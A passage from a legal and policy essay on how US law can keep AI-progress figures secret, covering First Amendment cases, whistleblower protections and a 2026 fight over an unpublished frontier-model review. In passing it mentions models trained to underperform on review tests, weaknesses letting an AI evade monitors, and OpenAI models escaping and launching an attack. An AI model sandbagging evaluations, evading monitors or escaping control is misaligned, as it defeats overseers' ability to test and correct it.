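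People who receive a secret also have some protection. In 1978 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Virginia newspaper publisher that had accurately reported a confidential inquiry into a judge. The Court later recalled in *Butterworth* that the state had offered little more than "assertion and conjecture" to show that it needed criminal penalties.

*Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001) went further, because someone had broken the law to get the information. An unknown person secretly recorded a phone call between two leaders of a teachers' union, and local media published it. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the media, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP). The text of the opinion on CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, gives the three facts that mattered:

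1. The media had played no part in the illegal recording.
2. They had obtained the tape lawfully, even though the person who made it had not acted lawfully.
3. The conversation concerned a matter of public interest.

A newspaper that received a leaked growth rate would probably meet all three conditions. A leaked training recipe is a harder case, because the justices said they did not need to decide whether the same protection extended to "disclosures of trade secrets" (quoted in Infoplease's *The Supreme Court*). The ruling did not protect the person who made the recording, and it would not protect an employee who stole the recipe.

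### Prior restraint

A *prior restraint* is a government order or licensing rule that stops speech before publication. Courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. Punishment after publication can also deter people from speaking, but the public can still see what the speaker said and judge whether the government was right to object.

In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a classified Defense Department study of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper because the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. Mark and Scher think the government must show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to block publication, but that phrase comes from Justice Potter Stewart's separate opinion. The Ninth Circuit has said that the Court's own brief opinion did not set a test, and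 it applied ordinary strict scrutiny in the Twitter case.

The government would find Stewart's version very hard to meet for a growth rate, because any harm would depend on what rivals decided to do after reading it. It would have a better chance under ordinary strict scrutiny, though still probably not a good one.

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government won an order blocking a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The judge thought that the information could endanger life, and that free speech would mean little to people who had died in a nuclear war. The ruling does not bind other courts because it came from a trial court, and no higher court reviewed it. The judge could also rely on a specific law, the Atomic Energy Act, and the weapon's effects were well known. Mark and Scher conclude that there is no clear precedent for a prior restraint based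 on a speculative risk, even an existential one.

Licensing is the other common form of prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cinemas get a censorship board's approval for every film. A system of that kind needs three safeguards:

- The board may block speech only briefly before a court considers the matter.
- The court must decide promptly.
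- The board must go to court itself and prove that the restriction is lawful.

The Ninth Circuit held that Twitter was not entitled to these exact safeguards, because the FBI was restricting only information that the government had supplied. In 2008, a federal appeals court in New York required similar safeguards for secrecy orders attached to national security letters, so courts disagree even about information that comes from the government. A law that made labs seek approval before publishing their own figures would be much more like the film board's review, so Congress would be wise to include all three safeguards.

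### Source code and export licenses

In the 1990s the government required a license to post encryption software online, since foreigners could download it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit held that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint. It reasoned that people can read source code, and that cryptographers use it to explain and test their ideas. It gave no opinion on object code, which people don't normally read. The decision is still influential, but it isn't binding because the court later withdrew it for a rehearing that never happened.

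In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court heard the case of a professor who wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It held that the First Amendment protects source code but that intermediate scrutiny applies, because code also makes a computer do something. It sent the case back without deciding whether the licensing rules met that standard.

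Courts have recently become more skeptical. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers, and New Jersey made it a crime to distribute such files to people in the state who aren't licensed or registered as manufacturers. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia dismissed the company's challenge to the law, in an opinion attached to Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026). The judges rejected the view that all code is speech, reasoning that an act such as robbing a bank isn't speech just because it can teach others how to do it.

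*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal comment, describes the court's new approach as a five-factor test. Judges must consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. Defense Distributed lost because it had not explained enough about its files. The decision still improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for code that a judge considers expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026). The Firearm Blog reports in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* that the company has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case.

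The five-factor test probably treats AI model weights as technical tools and research papers as expression. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, because nobody discusses billions of numbers one by one. They think the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, which engineers write for one another to read. The Philadelphia court noted that other judges had treated aeronautical charts as technical tools but a book about mushrooms as pure expression. A settings file that starts a training run resembles the charts, while a paper explaining why the settings work resembles the book. A growth rate isn't code, so a court would have no reason to ask whether it was functional.

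Whether an export license is a prior restraint depends largely on what the speaker needs it for. If a researcher needs one to publish a paper, the license is much like the film board's approval, so the current exemption for published information is very important. Requiring a license to send a training recipe privately to one engineer abroad is easier to defend. Mark and Scher cite a 2008 case in which a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss charges over the export of nuclear simulation software, although the defendant argued that code is speech.

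The June 2026 order against Anthropic restricted access to models but did not stop anyone from publishing a paper. EFF argues that the order raised the same concerns as the encryption rules, because people need access to software tools to express themselves. This argument stretches the older cases somewhat, since Bernstein wanted to publish his own code and Anthropic's customers wanted to use someone else's program. No court has ruled on EFF's argument yet, although the Legion LegalTech suit included a related one.

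### Four possible rules

Imagine that a lab measures a threefold speed-up in its research, and that Congress or an agency wants to keep the figure secret. It could use any of four rules:

| Rule | Likely standard of review | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The lab may not publish its own figure | Strict scrutiny, with a strong presumption against any prior restraint | Unconstitutional, except perhaps for a very short ban |
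| The lab may not repeat a regulator's finding about its speed | Strict scrutiny in California and other western states; possibly intermediate scrutiny elsewhere | Valid if publication would cause specific harm |
| The lab must keep secrets in return for a contract or benefit | Reasonableness for information the government supplied or paid for; much stricter review for the lab's own research | Depends on how far the condition extends |
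| An employee may not disclose the figure | A lenient test for government staff; strict scrutiny if a special law silences lab staff | Usually valid for government staff, doubtful for a special law |

The government's best argument is that national security is a compelling interest and that judges should respect officials' predictions about it. Mark and Scher point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. If a lab wanted to publish its own figure showing a threefold speed-up, the government could argue that this would likewise help an adversary by showing it where to direct its spies.

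The lab would reply that it produced the figure itself, that the public needs it, and that the government could protect the training recipe instead. It could also cite METR's published estimate for Anthropic and ask what harm had followed. The lab's argument seems much stronger, since strict scrutiny requires the government to choose a less restrictive rule if one would work as well. The government could cite the rules on Safeguards Information, which apply to private nuclear plants, but those rules protect information such as guard plans, which is directly useful to an attacker.

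Officials might also try to avoid strict scrutiny by calling the figure commercial speech, which gets less protection. That argument could work for an advertising slogan but would be weaker for a safety report. The most defensible ban would last a few weeks, cover a sudden jump that nobody outside the lab knew about, and require officials to persuade a judge that publication would cause a specific danger.

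Suppose a lab estimates that the speed-up is threefold, but a regulator's examiner thinks it is fourfold. The lab could publish its own estimate, but the government might be able to stop it from repeating the examiner's. The government's best argument is that the lab learned of the finding only through a confidential examination. A finding might also reveal other companies' secrets, for example if the examiner had ranked the lab against its rivals.

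The lab would respond that the finding is about its own work and that a ban on disclosing it would shield the regulator from criticism. Under a ban, the lab could not publicly point out even an obvious mistake by the examiner. Secrecy in bank examinations is usually justified as encouraging candor, but a judge applying strict scrutiny might not find that reason compelling. Officials would therefore do better to identify the harm from disclosing a particular finding than to follow bank regulators in making every finding secret.

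If the restriction is **a condition on a contract or benefit**, the government would rely on *Snepp* and argue that the lab signed voluntarily. This argument is persuasive if an agency paid for the measurement or gave the lab secret data to make it. It is much weaker if a lab sells an agency an ordinary chatbot and the contract forbids the lab to publish anything about the speed of its research. Such a lab might hold no government secrets, whereas Snepp held a position of trust that gave him frequent access to them.

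The lab would invoke the doctrine of *unconstitutional conditions*, under which the government may not use a benefit to control speech unrelated to that benefit. It could also argue that it risked retaliation if it refused. EFF says the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply chain risk in retaliation, after the company publicly refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or spying on Americans. A preliminary injunction kept those sanctions from taking effect. If a lab could show that an agency had threatened similar treatment, its agreement to keep a secret would look much less voluntary.

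**An employee's disclosure.** An official who reads a figure in a lab's confidential report and tells a journalist is in much the same position as Snepp. The Court said in a footnote that the CIA could place "reasonable restrictions" on its staff even without a written agreement. The official's best argument is that the public interest in the figure outweighs the agency's need for secrecy, and courts sometimes weigh the two when government employees speak about matters of public concern.

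The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers, so a researcher whose lab fires her for breaking a confidentiality agreement will usually have no constitutional claim. But if Congress made it a crime for AI researchers to disclose progress metrics, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. The government would argue that the researcher learned the metrics in a position of trust and that a leak can't be undone. She would answer that trade secret law already covers technical methods, and that a special law against disclosing the pace of progress would mostly silence people who want to warn the public.

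A researcher or official might also have a defense under a whistleblower law, as the air marshal Robert MacLean did, but Congress creates those defenses and could change them.

### Requiring labs to report

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak, which could affect a rule requiring a lab to tell a regulator its growth rate. But companies already give regulators much information, from tax returns to Form PF, and courts seldom treat this as a free-speech problem. When a law requires a business to disclose plain facts about its products or services, judges often ask only whether the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome.

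Two decisions against California show how a reporting law could fail in court. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made charities give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors. The state had promised to keep the names secret, but it collected them from thousands of charities and rarely used them to start an investigation. The case was about freedom of association, which reporting a growth rate does not involve. Still, an AI regulator would be less likely to lose a legal challenge if it asked only for figures it planned to use.

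In 2024, after X (formerly Twitter) sued, the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a law that required social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech and extremism. The court applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies state their views on controversial questions. Requiring a lab to report a measured growth rate, with its method and margin of error, seems much safer legally than requiring it to explain whether it considers its progress dangerous. A lab could object that even a growth rate depends on disputed assumptions, but the regulator could let the lab add an explanation or a second estimate.

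Requiring a lab to report confidentially is usually easier to defend than forcing it to make a public statement, because the lab does not have to deliver the government's message to its customers. But the regulator's promise of secrecy should bind the people who receive the report. In the Seattle Times case, Washington State's highest court suggested that people who receive information the government has forced others to hand over may use it only for the purposes the government has authorized. The court did not suggest that the people who handed it over lose the right to discuss it.

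Congress should also write the duty to report separately from any ban on publication, and state that each stays in force if a court strikes down the other. The regulator would then still receive the figures without the ban.

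## Whether these controls spare oversight

A secrecy rule can be constitutional and still stop people from catching a mistake. The usual argument for intermediate controls is that they do less of this harm than classification, because more people may see information that requires no security clearance. This is true only for some overseers, and also depends on how readily officials use the weaker controls.

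### Who can see what

The table shows who could see an AI company's progress information under each control, and by what route. Under all of them, a court or a committee of Congress can also try to subpoena the company itself, a route the table leaves out.

| Control | Congress | Courts | Inspectors general | State regulators | Outside researchers | Journalists | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
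| Classification | Yes, mostly through committees | Yes, a judge in private | Yes, by law | Rarely, with clearance | Rarely, with clearance | Only after declassification | With clearance and a need to know |
| CUI | Yes, on request | Yes, as ordinary evidence | Yes, by law | Yes, for a government purpose | If an agency agrees to share | Through FOIA, unless an exemption applies | For a government purpose |
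| SGI and UCNI | Yes, through committees | Yes, in a FOIA case | Yes, by law | With a need to know | By application, or in a licensing hearing | No, FOIA exempts it | With a need to know |
| Deemed-export rules | Commerce Department files, if the responsible committee's chair or senior minority member asks | In an enforcement case | Commerce Department files only | If the company shares | If the company shares; some foreigners need a license | If the company publishes | Yes, but some foreigners need a license |
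| Bank examination secrecy | Yes, on request | Facts; opinions for good cause | Yes, by law | Bank supervisors, by agreement | With the regulator's permission | No, FOIA exempts it | The bank's own staff |
| Form PF | Yes, if it keeps the secret | In suits the government brings | Yes, by law | No route | Combined statistics | Combined statistics | The filer's own staff |
| SB 53 summaries | No route | No route | No route | Emergency services staff who need to know | No route | No, state law exempts them | The company's own staff |
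| Frontier Model Forum | No route | No route | No route | No route | No route | No route | Members' safety and security staff |
| Negotiated hold | If officials tell it | No order to review | The agency's own records | No route | If the company agrees | Only through leaks | A small team |

Classification interferes with oversight less than its reputation suggests. Members of Congress don't need clearances, judges can read secret documents in private, and inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal agencies, have a legal right to their agency's records. Classification mainly excludes people with no official role. CUI and the nuclear controls give more of those people access, especially state officials and researchers whom an agency wants to consult.

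The Forum and the negotiated hold involve the least law of any control in the table and give official overseers the fewest ways to review them. An inspector general can't audit a warning that one lab sent to five others, and a judge can't review a negotiated hold because nobody issued an order. These controls can therefore leave Congress and the courts with less oversight than classification would.

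A "yes" under Congress also usually depends on the majority party, which controls committee subpoenas. A member of the minority can usually only request information by letter, and the letter may go unanswered. The Export Control Reform Act is an exception, because it also lets the responsible committee's senior minority member obtain license applications and similar records.

### The air marshal's text message

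The best evidence that weak controls spare oversight comes from the case of Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal based in Las Vegas. In July 2003 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) warned its marshals, who travel armed on passenger planes, about a possible hijacking plot. Days later it texted them that all overnight missions from Las Vegas were canceled. A supervisor told him the agency wanted to save money on hotels. MacLean thought the decision was dangerous and illegal, so he told a reporter. Members of Congress protested, and the agency reversed the decision within a day of the story.

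The agency fired him in 2006 for disclosing *Sensitive Security Information* (SSI), an unclassified category for facts whose disclosure could harm transport security. It had sent the message to ordinary phones without any marking, and formally designated the message as SSI only after firing him.

The Whistleblower Protection Act protects federal employees who reveal what they reasonably believe is lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to the public. It doesn't protect them for going to the press if an executive order specifically requires secrecy for national defense or foreign affairs, as with classified information, or if the disclosure is "specifically prohibited by law".

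In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that a regulation is not a "law" in this sense. Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation" elsewhere in the same Act, so it presumably meant something narrower here. A statute required the TSA to write rules against disclosing SSI, but it left the agency to decide what needed protection, so the Court held that the statute did not itself prohibit any disclosure. MacLean got his job back later that year. If the TSA had classified the text message, he would almost certainly have lost the case.

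Suppose an employee of CAISI, the government's AI testing center, tells a reporter that a lab's research has tripled in speed and that nobody is checking its safeguards. A CUI mark on the lab's report should not remove her whistleblower protection, because the marking rules are a regulation rather than a statute, and the executive order behind them doesn't specifically require anyone to keep AI figures secret.

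But the government would probably cite the Trade Secrets Act, a statute that covers companies' confidential data. If a court accepted that as a specific prohibition, *MacLean* would protect employees who expose their own agency's failures much better than those who reveal a company's numbers. NSA staff have even less protection, since the Whistleblower Protection Act excludes the intelligence agencies. Separate laws protect them only if they report through approved channels, such as an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees.

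Congress could also take the protection away with a single sentence, such as "no federal employee may disclose a covered developer's rate of progress". The Court pointed out that Congress could change the result, and that the President could do so by executive order. The nuclear statutes may be a borderline case, because they describe the protected information in detail but leave agencies to prohibit its disclosure. An AI secrecy law meant to keep MacLean's protection should therefore state that it is not a specific prohibition under the Whistleblower Protection Act.

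### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add

None of this helps researchers at private labs, because they are not federal employees. SB 53 forbids large AI developers in California from punishing employees who report a catastrophic risk to state or federal authorities, but it protects only those whose job includes assessing or managing serious safety incidents. An engineer who notices that research has sped up may therefore not be protected.

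Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act with members of both parties in May 2025. The bill would cover employees and contractors generally, and they could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. It would protect reports of lawbreaking, of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, and of a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. A worker whose employer retaliated could complain to the Department of Labor and later go to court, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. A confidentiality agreement could not waive these rights.

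The bill would not protect a researcher just for revealing a growth rate. She would have to reasonably believe that the rate showed one of the listed problems, for example that the lab had doubled its pace and ignored signs that its monitoring was failing. The bill also would not protect her for going to a journalist, as MacLean did. That limit may be sensible for training recipes, but it is harder to defend for a plain warning about speed, because the official who receives a report may be the person who wants it kept quiet.

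### A uranium spill and a flood

The evidence on the other side comes largely from Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) documents that officials had marked "official use only", a much looser label than Safeguards Information.

Nuclear Fuel Services, a company in Erwin, Tennessee, made fuel for the Navy's reactors. In 2004, at the request of the Energy Department's naval reactor office, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began treating documents about the plant as "official use only" and removed more than 1,700 of them from public view. In March 2006, about nine gallons of highly enriched uranium solution leaked at the plant and spread across the floor toward an elevator pit. If enough had collected there, it could have started a chain reaction and killed a worker.

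The public learned of the spill over a year later, when the NRC described it in an annual report to Congress on serious events. By then the commission had settled with the company in an order it also withheld, so people living nearby didn't know they could ask for a hearing.

The Navy had good reasons to protect the way its fuel is made, but the fact of the Erwin uranium spill revealed nothing about that process. Officials hid both because they applied the label to whole documents. An AI agency could easily do the same to an incident report that contained one paragraph about a training method. A rule that officials mark each paragraph separately and a legal duty to report serious incidents regardless of any marking would deal with this. The Erwin spill became public through the report to Congress, which worked because the law set a date for it.

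The Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina is a harder case. It stands downstream of a large dam whose failure could cause a flood that disables the equipment that cools the reactors. NRC staff had pressed the plant's owner about this risk since at least 2008, but the commission withheld much of the correspondence as security-related. In 2012 Richard Perkins, an NRC engineer who had led a study of such floods, told the agency's inspector general that officials had misused the security label to hide embarrassing information. A colleague, Lawrence Criscione, sent the NRC's chairman a letter about the danger, with copies to members of Congress, and it became public. The inspector general then investigated Criscione over the letter's release, but prosecutors did not charge him.

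At Oconee, officials could at least argue that details about the dam would help a terrorist. The sensitive information was partly the danger itself, as it would be for an unfixed weakness that let an AI evade its monitors. Marking paragraphs separately would not solve that. A deadline would be a better safeguard. Officials could withhold the weakness while the company fixes it, but after a set period they would have to publicly disclose at least that it exists or explain the delay to an independent panel. Staff such as Perkins also need to be able to complain to a panel outside the agency, because an inspector general may investigate the person who complained.

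### Why weak labels spread

In 2014 Republican and Democratic staff of the House oversight committee reported on the TSA's use of the "sensitive security information" (SSI) label. They found that the agency had improperly applied the label to some information to avoid releasing it, and had released other information against the advice of its own SSI office. In effect, senior officials sometimes used the label to manage the news. The staff said the agency had improved since their investigation began.

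Congress had already tried to limit SSI with a 2006 law that made most of it available on request after three years unless the department gave a written reason to keep it secret. But an expiry date does little about a label that officials should never have applied, and a document may lose its news value long before three years pass. Audits would help more. An inspector general could check a random sample of marked documents every year and publish the share that were wrongly marked. The office that decides on markings should also be able to record its objection when a superior overrules it.

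Classification is limited by a harm test, end dates and an appeals panel. An employee who wrote "official use only" on a memo usually faced none of these limits. The CUI program has stricter rules than the old labels, but the agency that applied a mark is still the first to hear any challenge to it.

A weaker control can hide more in total even if each use of it hides less. Suppose an agency holds 1,000 reports on AI progress. If officials could withhold them only by classifying them, they might classify 10, and outsiders would see none of those. If a quick mark were enough, they might mark 200. Even if requests and appeals eventually freed half of those, outsiders would still miss 100. These numbers are invented, but an agency would need to count the real ones before claiming that its weaker label was less harmful.

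Classification has failures of its own, and outsiders rarely learn enough to challenge them. It also would have left MacLean without a defense. Weaker labels are easier for officials to impose than classification, but they are also easier for everyone else to get around if they know the information exists.

### The unpublished review of frontier models

The current test of whether informal secrecy spares oversight is the federal government's review of new AI models. President Trump ordered the review on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, whose text appears in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order has two main parts:

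- **A classified benchmarking process** to measure how good AI models are at hacking and defending computers. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as *covered frontier models*.
- **A voluntary framework** under which companies can give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to other *trusted partners*, organizations that the company and the government choose together for early access.

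The order does not make the framework classified, and it says nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. But Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that officials almost immediately told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order.

On August 3 an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). According to Constantin, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies were among those who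 went to Washington on August 4 to discuss it. Outside researchers therefore could not read the rules that were available to the companies under review.

Keeping the tests secret is easy to defend. Semafor argued that the review's real use is to give the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. A company that knew the questions could also train its model to do badly on them and avoid review. These reasons don't justify hiding how long a review lasts or who gets early access. In The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, said there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works.

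### What the lawsuit produced

Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. It said it wanted only the framework's text, the terms, the participants and the legal authority, not classified benchmarks or thresholds. It argued that Congress cannot oversee a program it has not seen, that courts cannot review action they cannot identify, and that excluded companies cannot know why they were left out. It also wanted a quick answer, because developers release new models every few weeks and each review may be over before the public learns the rules. State officials had an interest too, and the filings listed in Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) include a declaration from Josh Becker, a California state senator.

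The first release, in September, was 132 pages long, but Marcus found that officials had blacked out nearly all of it. The rest showed little more than that two White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request and reached an agreement with the government. The government still refused to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

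The refusal came on October 30. The government had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the list of withheld documents that came with the letter:

| What Protect Democracy wanted | What the government listed | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | A seven-page document dated July 31 | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute) and 5 (internal advice) |
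| Its legal authority | A seven-page draft executive order dated May 24 | 5 |
| The trusted partners | 28 messages to AI labs, 46 pages in all | 1, 3 and 4 (confidential business information) |
| Terms for joining Gold Eagle, the AI cybersecurity clearinghouse | Nothing described as such | None |

The claim to Exemption 1 is surprising, because an official had called the framework unclassified in August. The official may have been wrong, or someone may have classified the document later, as the classification order allows. The letter says disclosure could cause "grave damage", which doesn't exactly match any of the three levels in the classification order. The government would also have to explain how it shared the rules with companies. If company staff without clearances saw the same text, a judge might doubt that it was properly classified.

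The other claims vary in strength:

- **Exemption 3** rests on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but a framework that officials wrote doesn't obviously count as threat information from companies.
- **Exemption 4** is more plausible for the trusted partners, because the government says their names come from companies' confidential customer lists. It would not justify hiding the criteria for choosing them.
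- **Exemption 5** covers legal advice and discussions before a decision, so it may well protect the draft order. Courts have generally not let agencies use it to hide rules that they actually apply. The government could answer that a voluntary framework isn't a rule.

Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims by November 6. Pressure outside the courts had not made the framework public. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of AI policy advocates, asked the President to publish it. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported in October that two Democratic senators wanted answers about the industry's influence on the framework. A week later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that it was still unclear which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from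 sharing models with foreign governments.

For almost three months, the government hid the framework by not publishing it, so outsiders had no secrecy decision to challenge and no official reason to rebut. When officials claimed Exemption 1, they became subject to a legal test that a judge can apply. The claim may still succeed, since judges often defer to the government on national security. But Protect Democracy can now ask who classified the framework, when, and what harm they expect.

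The companies were more open about a serious failure than the government has been about its rules. OpenAI published a 37-page report within about six weeks of the July attack by its escaped models. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the AI agents' actions. Protect Democracy points out that these evaluators can't know whether the federal review tests for the same kind of failure.

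### Opening the rules without opening the tests

Export control offers a precedent for partial disclosure. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that officials have long published the thresholds that trigger controls, such as the key length of encryption software, while keeping their assessment methods secret. She wants the AI framework to state which kinds of capability trigger a review, so that developers can predict whether their models will be covered. A rival would learn very little from a list of capabilities, though a developer could aim just below a precise score if one were published.

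De Mooy also proposes safeguards that this framework, like many weak labels, appears to lack:

1. A review would have a maximum length, and the company could release the model when time ran out unless officials invoked a specific legal power.
2. Officials would give written reasons for each decision, and the company could appeal to a different authority.
3. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long it took and what it decided.
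4. If officials failed to report, they would have to notify an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would end the program unless lawmakers renewed it.

Automatic consequences are the most important safeguard when information about AI progress is kept secret, because the others depend on officials doing what they promised. Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had full access and still acted too late, so adding an automatic consequence is more useful than giving overseers more access.

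The NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners and that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, because their contracts keep them financially independent of AI companies. The centers could catch technical errors without making the tests public, but they would be worse at resisting pressure because they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

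The public learned more from the government's list of withheld documents, which Protect Democracy had to sue to get, than from the 132 blacked-out pages. Similarly, readers could tell from METR's notices about its redactions which conclusions rested on hidden evidence. Congress could also require agencies to publish such a list every 90 days for any AI progress information they withhold, giving each document's date and subject, the legal reason for withholding it and the official responsible. Agencies could leave out an entry that would reveal an unknown breakthrough, but they would have to show that entry to Congress.
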